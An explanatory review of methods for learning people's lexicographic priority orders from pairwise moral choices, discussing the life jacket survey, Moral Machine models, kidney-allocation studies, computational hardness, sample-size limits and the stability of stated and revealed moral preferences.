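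In Lex Learning, if dependents come next, this lowers the chance that they get the right direction from certainty to two in three. A greedy method that always took the highest validity would, as a result, put "sicker first" in second place, and its score would fall from six to five. Each run is less likely to succeed, but keeping the best of many runs limits the damage because the final score counts every answer.

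### Voting among the orders that fit

All these methods return a single order, even when several fit the answers equally well. Suppose a participant has given only answer 2 and the directions are known. The answer shows that youth ranks above dependents, but health could be first, second or third. An exhaustive search would find three orders that fit perfectly, and a greedy method would pick one of them arbitrarily.

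Yaman, Walsh and colleagues (2008) proposed model voting in *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models*. A computer draws a sample of orders that fit all the person's answers and predicts the option that more of these orders favour. For example, if the next question sets a younger person against a healthier one, and two of three sampled orders favour the younger person, the computer predicts that choice. The sample can include orders that ignore some of the features.

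Their other method, variable voting, ranks the features themselves. All features start in the top rank. For each comparison, the highest-ranked features on which the two options differ vote for the option they favour. If the option the person chose doesn't win outright, every feature that voted against it drops one rank. The method repeats this for all the answers until the ranks stop changing. On the original six answers, it soon reaches the order youth, dependents, health. Answer 1 moves dependents and health down to the second rank, and answer 3 moves health down to the third.

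Yaman and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people who followed a randomly generated order of 15 features. With 2 to 20 answers to learn from, both voting methods predicted new choices better on average than the greedy method. The gap was largest for the worst order the greedy method could produce, which after two answers was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

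However, the simulated people never made mistakes, and voting depends heavily on this. If the contradictory answer (−, +, 0) is added to the example, variable voting lowers youth, dependents and health in turn until all three share the bottom rank. It then merely counts the features on which each person is ahead. Model voting also fails, because every feature is now wrong in at least one answer. The sampling procedure can't choose even a first feature, so every prediction is a tie. Voting also makes the result somewhat less readable, since the majority verdict of many orders may not match any single order that a person could inspect.

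A more widely useful idea from the same paper is to sort the features into tiers before looking at the data. Sorting nine features into three tiers of three reduces the number of possible orders, including those that ignore some features, from more than 900,000 to 646. In the simulations, correct tiers improved predictions most when there were few answers. Mohsin and colleagues suggest a similar approach for moral dilemmas, using ethical constraints to fix some priorities in advance and learning the rest from the data. For instance, a hospital could require that chance of survival always rank above income. The learned order would then reflect the hospital's view on that point, even if the participant disagreed.

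### Fitting an order to answers that contain errors

Market researchers have long dealt with inconsistent answers. Kohli and Jedidi asked 69 MBA students to rate 16 laptops, which gave up to 120 comparisons per student. They fitted priority orders with a greedy method that minimises wrong predictions, then used statistical tests to choose a model for each student. If a weighted sum fitted significantly better than their most flexible lexicographic model, they chose the weighted sum. Otherwise they chose the simplest lexicographic model that did not fit significantly worse than the most flexible one.

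By this standard, 46 students were assigned some kind of lexicographic model, but only 14 of them were assigned the plain rule. The rest needed variants, such as one that treats two brands as equal. The procedure favours priority orders when data are scarce, because a small sample may not reveal a real difference. The weighted sums were also at a disadvantage because the program that fitted them minimised a different measure of error from the one used in the comparison.

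Kohli and Jedidi also tested their greedy method on simulated people whose preferences they knew. They reversed 5% or 20% of the answers at random and compared the learned order with the true one. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Tau averaged 0.97 with 5% errors and 0.85 with 20% across all the simulations, which included some weighted-sum preferences. In the hardest case for the plain rule, with eight features and 20% errors, it fell to 0.63. Each simulated person answered at least 276 comparisons, about nine times as many as a participant in the life jacket survey.

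Kohli and colleagues built the errors into the model itself. Each feature gets a positive importance, and for every choice the person in effect draws a priority order at random, in which more important features tend to come higher. When two options differ on several features, the chance that a given feature ranks highest among them is its share of their total importance. This gives a simple formula:

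probability of choosing an option = (importance of the features that favour it) ÷ (importance of all the features that differ).

Suppose that youth has an importance of 8, dependents 3 and health 1. Someone who is younger but has fewer dependents and worse health has an 8/12, or 67%, chance of getting the jacket. If the importances were 10,000, 100 and 1, the chance would be 99%, and the person choosing would behave almost exactly as if following a fixed priority order.

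A computer then searches for the importances that make the observed answers most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. For the seven-answer example with the original contradiction, and with the directions known, the solution can be found by hand. No answer requires health to outrank anything, so its importance shrinks towards zero. Youth and dependents then conflict in three answers, two of which favour youth, so youth gets twice the importance of dependents. The fitted model therefore ranks youth above dependents two times out of three. The greedy method had to count answer 7 as an error, but this model treats it as something the participant does a third of the time.

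Kohli and colleagues obtain a single order by drawing 1,000 orders from the fitted model and keeping the one that reproduces the most answers. Like Lex Learning, the method relies on repeated random draws, but it mostly draws orders that are already likely to fit. They tested it on 137 people who had each chosen from 15 sets of three tablet computers. Comparing the chosen tablet in each set with each of the two rejected ones gave 30 comparisons per person, the same number as in the life jacket survey. The table shows the share of comparisons that some of the methods predicted correctly.

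| Method | Answers used for fitting | Held-back answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with random errors | 84.4% | 76.4% |
| Greedy method | 87.3% | 78.4% |
| Local search (swaps two places in the order while this helps) | 91.5% | 76.8% |
| Best of 1,000 draws from the fitted model | 94.7% | 81.8% |

Local search fitted the known answers better than the greedy method did but predicted new ones slightly worse. This is a sign of overfitting, where a model adapts to chance patterns in the data, so searching harder for the best fit doesn't guarantee better predictions. The statistical method improved both the fit and the predictions, perhaps because fitting the importances first favours orders that many of the answers support.

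The orders in this study rank individual levels, such as "costs at most $299" or "is an iPad", which makes them more flexible than a plain ranking of features. These results don't justify expecting 82% accuracy on moral dilemmas. In the life jacket survey, with the same number of answers per person, Lex Learning's accuracy dropped from 78% on the answers used for fitting to 62% on held-back ones.

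### Why the best order is hard to compute in general

Schmitt and Martignon proved that when no order fits every choice, finding the order with the fewest errors is NP-complete. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known method finds them in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. Booth and colleagues showed that the problem remains NP-complete when the directions also have to be learned.

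The proof shows that a fast learner of priority orders would also solve a well-known puzzle about networks. Suppose that a museum wants to place guards at the junctions of its corridors, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other, and wants to use as few guards as possible. Turn each junction into a feature and add one extra feature. Then construct the following answers:

- For each junction, the chosen option is behind on that junction's feature and ahead on the extra one. An order gets this answer wrong if it ranks the junction above the extra feature.
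- For each corridor, the chosen option is ahead on the features of both its ends and behind on the extra one. An order gets this answer right only if it ranks at least one of the two ends above the extra feature.

Ranking a junction above the extra feature corresponds to placing a guard there, and each guard adds one error. Leaving a corridor unguarded also adds one error, so it is no better than placing a guard at one end. The smallest number of errors therefore equals the smallest number of guards needed to cover every corridor. This guard problem, which computer scientists call vertex cover, was already known to be NP-complete.

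Finding a nearly optimal order is hard too. Schmitt and Martignon also proved that no fast method can guarantee to keep the number of errors within a fixed multiple of the minimum, such as twice or ten times, unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems. But a simple method gets at least half as many answers right as the best order does. It takes the features in any sequence and gives each the direction that agrees with more of the comparisons still undecided. The two results are compatible. If the best order makes one error in 30 answers, an order that gets half of the answers right makes 15 errors, fifteen times the minimum.

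The difficulty depends on the kind of data. In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) study the case where a seller knows which products customers bought but not which ones they rejected. The aim is to find an order that places the purchased products as high as possible on average, and for plain priority orders a computer can do this quickly. If the features are yes-or-no, the method prefers the value of each feature that is more common among the purchases, and puts the features with the most lopsided counts first.

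Hospital records of who received a kidney would be a risky source of moral priorities, even though they look similar. If most patients on the waiting list were middle-aged, most recipients would be too, and the method would learn a preference for the middle-aged even if no doctor had one. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because they also record who was not chosen.

These hardness results describe how the work grows as features are added. They are no obstacle in the life jacket survey, where a computer can try every order of the seven features. Schmitt and Martignon are right that priority orders can't be learned efficiently as the number of features grows, but this matters little for surveys of this size. The difficulties in such surveys come from the number and reliability of the answers.

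### How many answers are enough?

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a type of model is one measure of how much data is needed to learn it. It is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which the model can match every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the two people differ only on age in one comparison, only on dependents in a second and only on health in a third. There are eight ways to answer these comparisons, and the model can fit each one with a suitable choice of directions. A perfect fit to these three answers is therefore no evidence that the person uses a priority order. With three features, the model cannot match every pattern of answers for any set of four comparisons, so its VC dimension is three.

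Schmitt and Martignon proved that the VC dimension of priority orders over yes-or-no features equals the number of features. For seven features it is 7, which is low for a family of 645,120 models. They proved the upper limit using the equivalence between priority orders and lopsided weighted sums, whose VC dimension was already known.

In learning theory, the number of randomly chosen answers needed to come close to the accuracy of the best order grows in proportion to this dimension and to the inverse square of the acceptable gap in accuracy. For seven features and a gap of ten percentage points, the number needed is 700 (7/0.1²) multiplied by a constant that depends on how certain one wants to be. This guarantee covers the worst case, and real data may require far fewer answers, but 30 answers are far too few for the guarantee to apply.

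Randomly chosen comparisons are also an inefficient way to learn the lower part of an order. Mohsin and colleagues drew the passengers' features largely at random to capture how the features work together. Suppose a participant puts age first and thinks of it in three equally common bands. Two random passengers fall into the same band a third of the time, so only about 10 of the 30 comparisons carry any information about the second feature. If that feature is dependents, with six equally common values, fewer than two comparisons carry information about the third. Even a good algorithm can do little better than guess the order of the features below that.

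### Choosing the next question

A researcher who chooses each question based on earlier answers can do much better, at least in theory. If the directions are known, about log₂(*n*!) questions are enough to identify any order of *n* yes-or-no features, and this number grows roughly as *n* log *n*. This result comes from Dombi, Imreh and Vincze. Booth and colleagues add that *n* more questions are needed if the directions are unknown.

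With seven features, the researcher first asks about seven pairs, each differing on a single feature, to learn which direction the participant prefers on each. The next question describes one person who is ahead on about half of the features and another who is ahead on the rest. The participant's choice shows which group contains the top feature. Splitting that group repeatedly identifies the feature after at most three questions in total. The researcher then gives both people the same value on that feature in all later pairs and searches for the second feature in the same way. Finding the entire order takes at most 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 14 questions, or 21 including the questions about direction. Each participant in the life jacket study answered nine more than that.

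But the procedure never checks an answer, so if the participant gets the first question about the order wrong, it looks for the top priority in the wrong half of the features. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 21 are right is only about 11%. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to 55%, if the errors are independent, but it takes 63 questions.

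Machine learning researchers call this general approach active learning, and several groups have used it to study views on fairness and healthcare. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) questioned whether it suits moral preferences, which may change while people think about the questions. They simulated people answering up to 50 comparisons and tested two active methods against random questions. One method selected the pair for which the current model's prediction was least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, selected the question whose answer was expected to be most informative.

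In one set of simulations, each person's preferences changed after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some people went from weighing all the features to using only one, others did the reverse, and others switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, both active methods were more accurate than random questioning. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered, in some cases within ten questions of an early change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen questions and fitted models using answers that no longer reflected the person's preferences.

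The Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise when the simulated people had fixed weights but sometimes erred in close cases. But when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, active learning was rarely better than asking questions at random. It also lost most of its advantage when the researcher fitted the wrong type of model, such as a weighted sum for people who followed a short series of if-then rules.

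Most of these simulated people used weighted sums, and so did the fitted models, so the results don't directly measure how well active questioning recovers a priority order. Mistaken answers probably harm the halving procedure more than the methods in the simulations. Those methods refit the model to all the answers after each question, so later answers can correct an earlier mistake, whereas the halving procedure permanently discards half of the candidates after a single answer. A safer design would repeat some early questions later in the survey and include some random ones, though adaptive questioning would then save fewer questions.

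## How well do learned priority orders predict moral choices?

In the life jacket survey, priority orders learned from part of a participant's answers predicted 62% of the answers the researchers had held back. Guessing would get 50%, and the other models in the same test got 64% or 65%. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that the priority orders did about as well as the other models because people may use a similar heuristic to make moral judgments. The results are compatible with that explanation, but people who weigh all the features against each other could have produced similar results.

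### The life jacket survey

Mohsin and colleagues recruited 700 people between October and December 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded 27 participants for noisy data, which left 673. About two-thirds were men, and 28% had completed college. Each participant was paid $0.85 for a task that the researchers expected to take five to seven minutes. Even seven minutes allows less than 25 seconds for each of the 17 scenarios, and a scenario with just two passengers includes 14 pieces of information about them.

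The researchers randomly generated 5,000 fictional passengers aged 5 to 72. Each had a 1% to 40% chance of surviving without the jacket, and having it raised that chance by 1 to 50 percentage points. A few rules excluded unlikely people, such as children under 15 with dependents.

In the *Titanic* scenario, which supplied six of each participant's 30 comparisons, the four passengers were two low-income men, aged 21 and 32, and a high-income woman and girl, aged 52 and 5. The girl has a high income because the researchers translated ticket class into income. All four passengers were in great health and had the same chances of survival. Because the female passengers were also the rich ones, choices in this scenario can't show whether a participant puts women first or the rich first.

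After the scenarios, participants scored the importance of each feature from 0 to 10 and explained their choices in writing.

### Accuracy of the five models

Mohsin and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers and tested it with five-fold cross-validation. They split the answers into five parts, fitted the model to four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted each part once.

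The study compared Lex Learning, its randomised greedy method, with four other models. One was logistic regression, a standard way to fit a weighted sum to choices between two options. Another was a decision tree, which is a flowchart of if-then questions. A third was a neural network, which passes the features through one or more "hidden" layers of adjustable weights, so it can represent complicated interactions between features.

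| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Lex Learning) | 78% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 79% | 64% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 64% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 84% | 65% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 90% | 64% |

The priority orders were the least accurate, but only by two or three percentage points. The survey contains 20,190 comparisons, so this gap is probably not due to chance. Still, the researchers' description of the results as "comparable" is fair. Someone who wants a readable rule gives up very little accuracy in this survey by choosing a priority order.

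None of the models predicted well. Every model scored at least 15 points lower on the held-back answers than on the answers used for fitting, and the larger neural network scored 26 points lower.

### Is 79.8% a good fit?

Mohsin and colleagues searched exhaustively for each participant's best-fitting order, which matched 79.8% of the answers on average. They concluded that people may have lexicographic preferences, because this was far better than a random classifier.

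The best of 645,120 models would score well above 50% even on random answers, so 50% is the wrong baseline for it. Suppose a participant flips a coin for each of 30 answers. A rule chosen in advance would match about 15 of them. A researcher who picks the best-fitting feature and direction after seeing the answers can expect to match nearly 20 (66%), even if no two passengers ever tie on a feature. When passengers do tie, the lower features in the order provide more chances to fit the coin flips. If each feature ties in a quarter of the comparisons, a rough calculation puts the expected score of a greedy method above 70%, and an exhaustive search would do at least as well. By this estimate, the best orders beat chance by less than 10 points, rather than the 30 that a 50% baseline would suggest.

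The researchers did not run this baseline. It would be easy to do by replacing every participant's answers with coin flips, repeating the search, and computing the average.

A better fit than coin-flippers produce would show that the answers have some pattern, but people who use no priority order can also produce a good fit. For example, a participant might count the features on which each passenger is ahead and save the passenger with the higher count. That passenger is ahead on more features, so is more likely to be ahead on whichever feature decides under a priority order, provided the order favours the same value of each feature as the participant does. With seven yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, any such order agrees with the participant on 79% of the pairs in which the counts differ.

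The passengers in the survey had more varied features than in this example, so the match with 79.8% is partly a coincidence. But the order used here was arbitrary, and the best one would match the tallier's answers even more closely.

The same figure can also be read as evidence against the lexicographic hypothesis. If a participant followed a priority order without mistakes, and saw the features as the model records them, the search would find an order that matched all 30 answers. On average, even the best order failed to match about six. If the participants did have priority orders, about a fifth of their answers must have been slips or the result of a mismatch between how they saw the features and how the researchers grouped them. That could be the case, since people completed the survey in a few minutes, but they may also have been making trade-offs that no priority order can represent.

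### Why are the test scores so close?

A model gains nothing on held-back answers by fitting noise, so testing on them avoids the problem of the missing baseline. The test accuracy of 62% shows that the learned orders captured something real about the participants. The similarity between the models is harder to interpret. If people chose by priority orders, a model of that form should have had an advantage over the others, but it had none.

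The simplest explanation is that all the models had too little data. With five-fold cross-validation, each was trained on only 24 answers. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper about a model of how people would allocate humanitarian aid, cites a rule of thumb that a neural network for choice data needs at least 50 observations per weight. By that standard, one participant's answers are too few to estimate a single weight. The networks' failure to beat the priority orders is therefore weak evidence about which kind of model is closer to the truth.

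The participants' own inconsistency may also limit prediction accuracy. No model can predict slips, and the researchers did not ask anyone the same question twice, so it is unclear how many of the wrongly predicted answers a perfect model could have got right.

The set-up may also have put the weighted sum at a disadvantage. Mohsin and colleagues describe their classifiers as taking the features of both passengers as input, 14 numbers in all. Unless the program adds a constraint, logistic regression must then learn from 24 answers that a feature such as age has equal and opposite weights for the two passengers. A priority order has this symmetry built in. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) instead fitted logistic regression to the differences between the two options, which halves the number of weights.

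It is also unclear how the researchers divided the rankings between fitting and testing. Of the 30 comparisons, 18 come from five rankings of three or four passengers. If a participant ranks Ana above Ben and Ben above Carla, then Ana is also above Carla. If the first two comparisons are used for fitting and the third is held back, the held-back answer follows from the other two. A priority order that gets the first two right must also get the third right, because it always ranks consistently, whereas a classifier that treats each pair separately can still get it wrong.

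Mohsin and colleagues report using five-fold cross-validation but do not say whether they kept comparisons from the same ranking together. If they split the comparisons at random, a held-back comparison between the top and bottom of a ranking of three could be inferred from the ranking's other two comparisons, which would both be in the training data about two times out of three. At most seven of the 30 comparisons follow from others in this way, so the effect on the average is limited. But the models were only two or three points apart, and this leak would have helped the priority orders most.

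The researchers also report no test of a single rule for everyone, such as always saving the younger passenger. If such a rule predicted about 62% of the answers too, learning each person's own priorities would not have improved the predictions.

Their group predictions, which combine individual models by voting, were no more decisive between the kinds of model.

### What participants said was important

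The importance scores provide a different check because they reflect what participants believed about their own priorities. On average, participants scored age and health highest, followed by the chances of survival, and gave low scores to gender and income. Mohsin and colleagues turned each participant's scores into an order and compared it with the best-fitting order from the exhaustive search. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.37, which means that, on average, the two orders agreed on which feature ranked higher in about 14 of the 21 pairs formed by the seven features.

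The largest discrepancies were in the features that participants had scored low. In many of the best-fitting orders, gender and income came before both chances of survival. The researchers infer that participants probably overlooked the survival chances when looking at actual passengers, although they considered them important in the abstract.

This may be right, which would matter to anyone building a system on people's stated principles. But the low correlation doesn't establish it, because 30 answers leave most of a participant's order undetermined. Suppose all participants reported their priorities perfectly, and the search found the top feature correctly but put the other six in a random order. The expected correlation would be 6/21, or 0.29. If the search got the top two right, it would be 11/21, or 0.52. The observed 0.37 lies between these values, so errors in the learned orders could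 fully explain why the correlation is low.

Fitting noise could also move gender and income up the order, because they have the fewest possible values of the seven features. Gender has only two, so about half of all pairs tie on it. An order that starts with gender leaves those pairs for later features to fit, while an order that starts with a finely graded feature leaves few. When the answers are random, the search is therefore slightly more likely to put features with few values first.

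Mohsin and colleagues also tested the stated orders directly. They ranked the features by each participant's scores, tried every combination of directions, and found that the best combination matched 65.2% of the participant's answers on average. They call this much worse than 79.8%, but an order fixed in advance has far less freedom to fit noise, so each figure is better compared with its own chance level. Coin-flip answers would give about 61% in this test, if each feature again ties in a quarter of the comparisons, so the stated orders did only slightly better than chance. This is a stronger reason than the correlation to doubt that participants followed the priorities they reported.

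But the scores may not describe a priority order. Someone who gives age a 9 and health an 8 may mean that both count a great deal and that much better health can make up for a few years of age. Turning those scores into "age first, then health" discards that information. The researchers conclude that presenting people with dilemmas is likely a better way to learn their priorities than asking for scores. One could test this by using the stated order to predict held-back answers and comparing its accuracy with the learned order's 62%.

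### Individual models of the Moral Machine data

The best-known data on moral dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each dilemma, the car will kill one of two groups. The groups are drawn from 20 types of character, such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete or a dog, and some of the pedestrians may be crossing illegally. Each session has 13 dilemmas.

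Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million of these comparisons to fit a separate model to each of 1.3 million visitors. Each model is a weighted sum of 23 features with random errors. The average visitor had answered only about 14 questions, fewer than the model's 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that so few answers may not be enough for truly accurate individual models.

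They could not check the visitors' models against a known truth, so they tested the learning method on simulated voters with 10 features. Each test used five options and checked whether the learned models of 20 voters picked the same group winner as the voters' true weights. The winners matched in 84.3% of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% with 100. These figures are not comparable with the 62% from the life jacket survey, because they concern group decisions, in which individual errors partly cancel out, and because the simulated voters really did use weighted sums.

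*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) tries to make up for the shortage of answers from each person by also using other people's answers. It describes characters by abstract features such as "old", "female" and "doctor", and assumes that each person's weights for these features vary around a group average. The model estimates the group average and the individual weights together, so a person who has never faced a choice involving a doctor gets a weight for "doctor" close to the group average. It can also learn correlations between weights, for example that someone who values infants highly probably values pregnant women highly too.

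They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and tested it on the other five, with groups of 4 to 128 people. Its accuracy rose steadily as the group grew. A version that treated every person separately did not improve, since nothing it learned about one person affected its predictions for another. Mohsin and colleagues also fitted every participant separately, so their results probably understate how accurate both priority orders and weighted sums could be with 30 answers per person. A method for learning priority orders could also use other people's answers, by starting from the orders that are common in the group.

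Kim and colleagues also found that, in 22,451 judgments from the United States, people tended to take longer over dilemmas in which the model gave the two outcomes similar probabilities. They saw this as support for the idea that people weigh values against each other, since close calls should take longer. But someone who goes down a priority list would also be slow when the options tie on the top features. Response times could help separate the two accounts, but only if researchers compared dilemmas with close scores to dilemmas with many ties.

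In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted a single model to all participants' decisions. They used 12.5 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to save, and held back a fifth for testing.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every character counts the same | 57.1% |
| One weight for humans, one for animals | 63.0% |
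| A weight for each type of character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus weights for swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

A model of this kind cannot get close to 100% accuracy, because it must make the same prediction for everyone and people disagree. The ranking of the models depended on the amount of data. The weighted sums did very well with as much data as a large laboratory experiment provides, and the neural network overtook them only at around 100,000 decisions. The entire life jacket survey has about 20,000 comparisons, and each of its models used only 24. With so little data, one would expect neural networks to have almost no advantage, as Mohsin and colleagues found, whatever rule the participants were using.

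Agrawal and colleagues then looked for dilemmas in which the neural network was right and the weighted sum was wrong. In one, the car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, and it could swerve and kill a cat that was crossing legally. The weighted sum added a penalty for illegal crossing to a penalty for swerving, so it gave the woman a 41% chance of being saved. In fact, 78% of people saved her. The weighted sum made similar mistakes when the groups differed in age, giving too much weight to the traffic signal and too little to saving the child.

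These mistakes would be expected if many people put humans before animals and consider the traffic signal only afterwards. When the researchers added features that mark a dilemma as humans against animals, old against young, and so on, the accuracy of the weighted sum rose to 77.1%, almost matching the neural network. This is better evidence for moral priorities than the 79.8% fit in the life jacket survey, because it rests on cases where a weighted sum without those features predicted something clearly different and was wrong. But it supports only a priority between particular features, and even that priority had exceptions, since people were much less inclined to favour the humans when all of them were criminals.

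None of these three studies fitted a priority order to the Moral Machine data, so they can't show whether such an order would have predicted individual visitors' answers better.

### Simulations in which the true rule is known

Researchers can check whether a model predicts real people's choices, but not whether it has found the rule behind those choices. Nowak describes this as the lack of an answer key. One solution is to simulate people who follow a known rule and test what the models learn from their choices. Two recent studies simulated lexicographic rules, among others.

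Cousins and colleagues created five simulated decision-makers that choose between kidney patients. They took their decision rules from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, a 2025 study in which people described how they make such choices. Two go through the features in order. One of them prefers a patient with dependents to a patient with none, then looks at the years of life the transplant would add, then at time waiting, and chooses at random if the patients are still tied. The other three decision-makers add up points or count features.

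Each of the five simulated people made 1,000 choices, and the researchers used 70% of them to fit the models. On average, logistic regression predicted 85% of the remaining choices, decision trees 82%, and the researchers' own model 89%. Their model learns a score for every value of a feature and adds the scores. Such a model can match a priority order exactly, as can a weighted sum with lopsided weights, so high accuracy alone does not show whether a person adds up scores or goes down a list of priorities.

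The same study found that logistic regression and the new model both predicted real kidney choices with about 90% accuracy. But each participant had answered more than 300 questions, about patients with only four or five features.

Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated choices under five rules that psychologists have proposed. One was a lexicographic semiorder that treated differences of up to a fifth of a feature's range as ties. Others included a weighted sum and a preference for options close to an ideal point. The researchers fitted four kinds of model to the choices and scored them mainly by a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.

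No model was best for every rule, and the best model for a given rule changed with the amount of data. For the semiorder, a generalised additive model, which adds up a learned curve for each feature, did best with 10 to 100 choices, and a type of neural network did best with 300. As the number of features rose from 2 to 15, the models' scores on the semiorder became 49% to 92% worse, while their scores on the weighted sum improved. If this carries over to surveys, lexicographic rules are particularly hard to learn with general-purpose models when people are described by many features.

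Cao and colleagues also fitted their models to 10 choices between energy policies from each of 822 people, then tested them on six more choices per person. Logistic regression most often predicted five or six of the six correctly, which matched the best of the other models. Yet for 78% of the participants, it assigned a probability of 0 or 1 to at least one choice, a sign of overfitting. A simple model can thus predict well from very few answers and still make a person's preferences look more certain than they are.

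Neither study fitted a priority order, so the most informative comparison has yet to be made. Researchers would simulate some people who follow a priority order and others who use a weighted sum, give each person 30 questions like those in the life jacket survey, and fit both kinds of model to everyone. If the two groups could not be told apart using the held-back answers, the similar test scores of real participants would not be evidence of how they choose.

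Random pairs of passengers are poorly suited to distinguishing talliers from people who follow a priority order. In the example with seven yes-or-no features, the two disagree on only about one in five of the pairs in which the tallier has a preference. A survey could concentrate on pairs in which one passenger is ahead on a participant's top feature and the other is ahead on everything else. A participant who follows a priority order will choose the first passenger, and a tallier will choose the second.

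## Do people and language models choose by a fixed order?

A model can predict someone's choices well without describing how that person makes them. A weighted sum with lopsided weights can match a priority order on every pair, so researchers can't tell from any number of pairwise choices whether a participant stopped at the first difference or added up all the features. To learn more, they have asked people to explain their choices, repeated questions on later days, offered compromises, and asked for the same preference in a different form.

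Suppose a participant follows a strict, fixed priority order that puts age first and favours children. The participant would give the same answer whenever the same pair came up. They would not consider saving any number of adults as good as saving 100 children, and they would reject any compromise that sacrifices a child, however many adults it saves.

### Explaining a kidney choice aloud

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that designs the rules. They named the features they thought relevant, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and gave their reasons. In the third pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain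 20 years. Twelve participants chose A and eight chose B.

Some explanations came close to a priority order. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the patients were close on years. Eight participants settled a difficult case on a single feature.

However, a single feature can decide a choice without being the person's top priority. One participant thought that the advantages and disadvantages in the third pair cancelled out, and therefore chose the patient who had waited longest. This person used waiting time as a tie-breaker after roughly weighing everything else. A researcher who saw only the choice might have concluded that waiting time was the top priority.

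Four participants gave the patients points. One counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, then added that dependents and years of life should count for more. The participant who put years of life first was also one of these four, so one person can describe both methods in the same interview.

Half of the participants did not use the features as the researchers had recorded them. Three of them considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the researchers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. Seven participants ignored differences they considered small.

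The importance of a feature could also depend on the other features. Two participants said that dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another said they put more weight on waiting time in the third pair because the patients were closer on the other features. Two fixed rules could also explain this last remark. If waiting time has a constant weight, it will decide more cases when the other differences shrink. Someone who goes down a list and treats small differences as ties will also reach waiting time more often.

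Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed doubt about their decisions.

At the end of the interviews, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, such as going with one's gut. Most gave the highest ratings to using if-then rules and to giving features weights. Many thought weights described them best, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Some also confused how they had chosen with the policy they would recommend, which the committee role may have encouraged. The importance scores in the life jacket survey predicted choices poorly, which is another reason for caution about self-reports. Twenty interviews are enough to show that people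 reason in all these ways, but not how common each way is.

### Asking the same question again

If people follow a fixed order, they should answer a repeated question the same way, apart from slips. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking participants to choose between kidney patients. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and ran up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, with the patients and features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise.

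Participants almost never changed their answers to comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed. On the controversial ones, they departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on average. Careless clicks can't explain much of this inconsistency, because a pop-up window in the second study asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

A later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons, with eight features per patient. Participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison.

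The repeated comparisons differed in how many features conflicted. In the two simplest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two most complex, four features favoured each patient. Participants were much more consistent on the simplest comparisons than on the others.

This is evidence against the idea that people follow a fixed order and occasionally slip. If someone's order starts with years of life and the patients differ on that feature, the other seven features should make no difference, so slips should be equally common in simple and complex comparisons. The pattern fits people who weigh the features against each other, since they would find it harder to choose between evenly matched patients. It also fits people who consider features one at a time, but in an order that varies between occasions, as in the random-order model of Kohli and colleagues. When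 seven of eight features favour the same patient, most orders lead to the same choice.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a weighted-sum model to each person's answers from each session and checked how often a person's models from two sessions made the same predictions for 10,000 random pairs. Agreement declined slightly as more time passed between the sessions (correlation −0.12). Some disagreement was inevitable, because each session contained mostly new random comparisons and 60 answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely. A simulation of people with constant weights would show how much disagreement to expect from these two causes alone.

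The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures of stability. The two largest groups were the 147 people with stable answers and stable models and the 153 with neither. The stable group relied on fewer features from the start and on still fewer in later sessions. The unstable group kept using many features and changed their relative importance the most. Models trained on one person's answers also predicted the unstable group much less accurately. One type of neural network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group.

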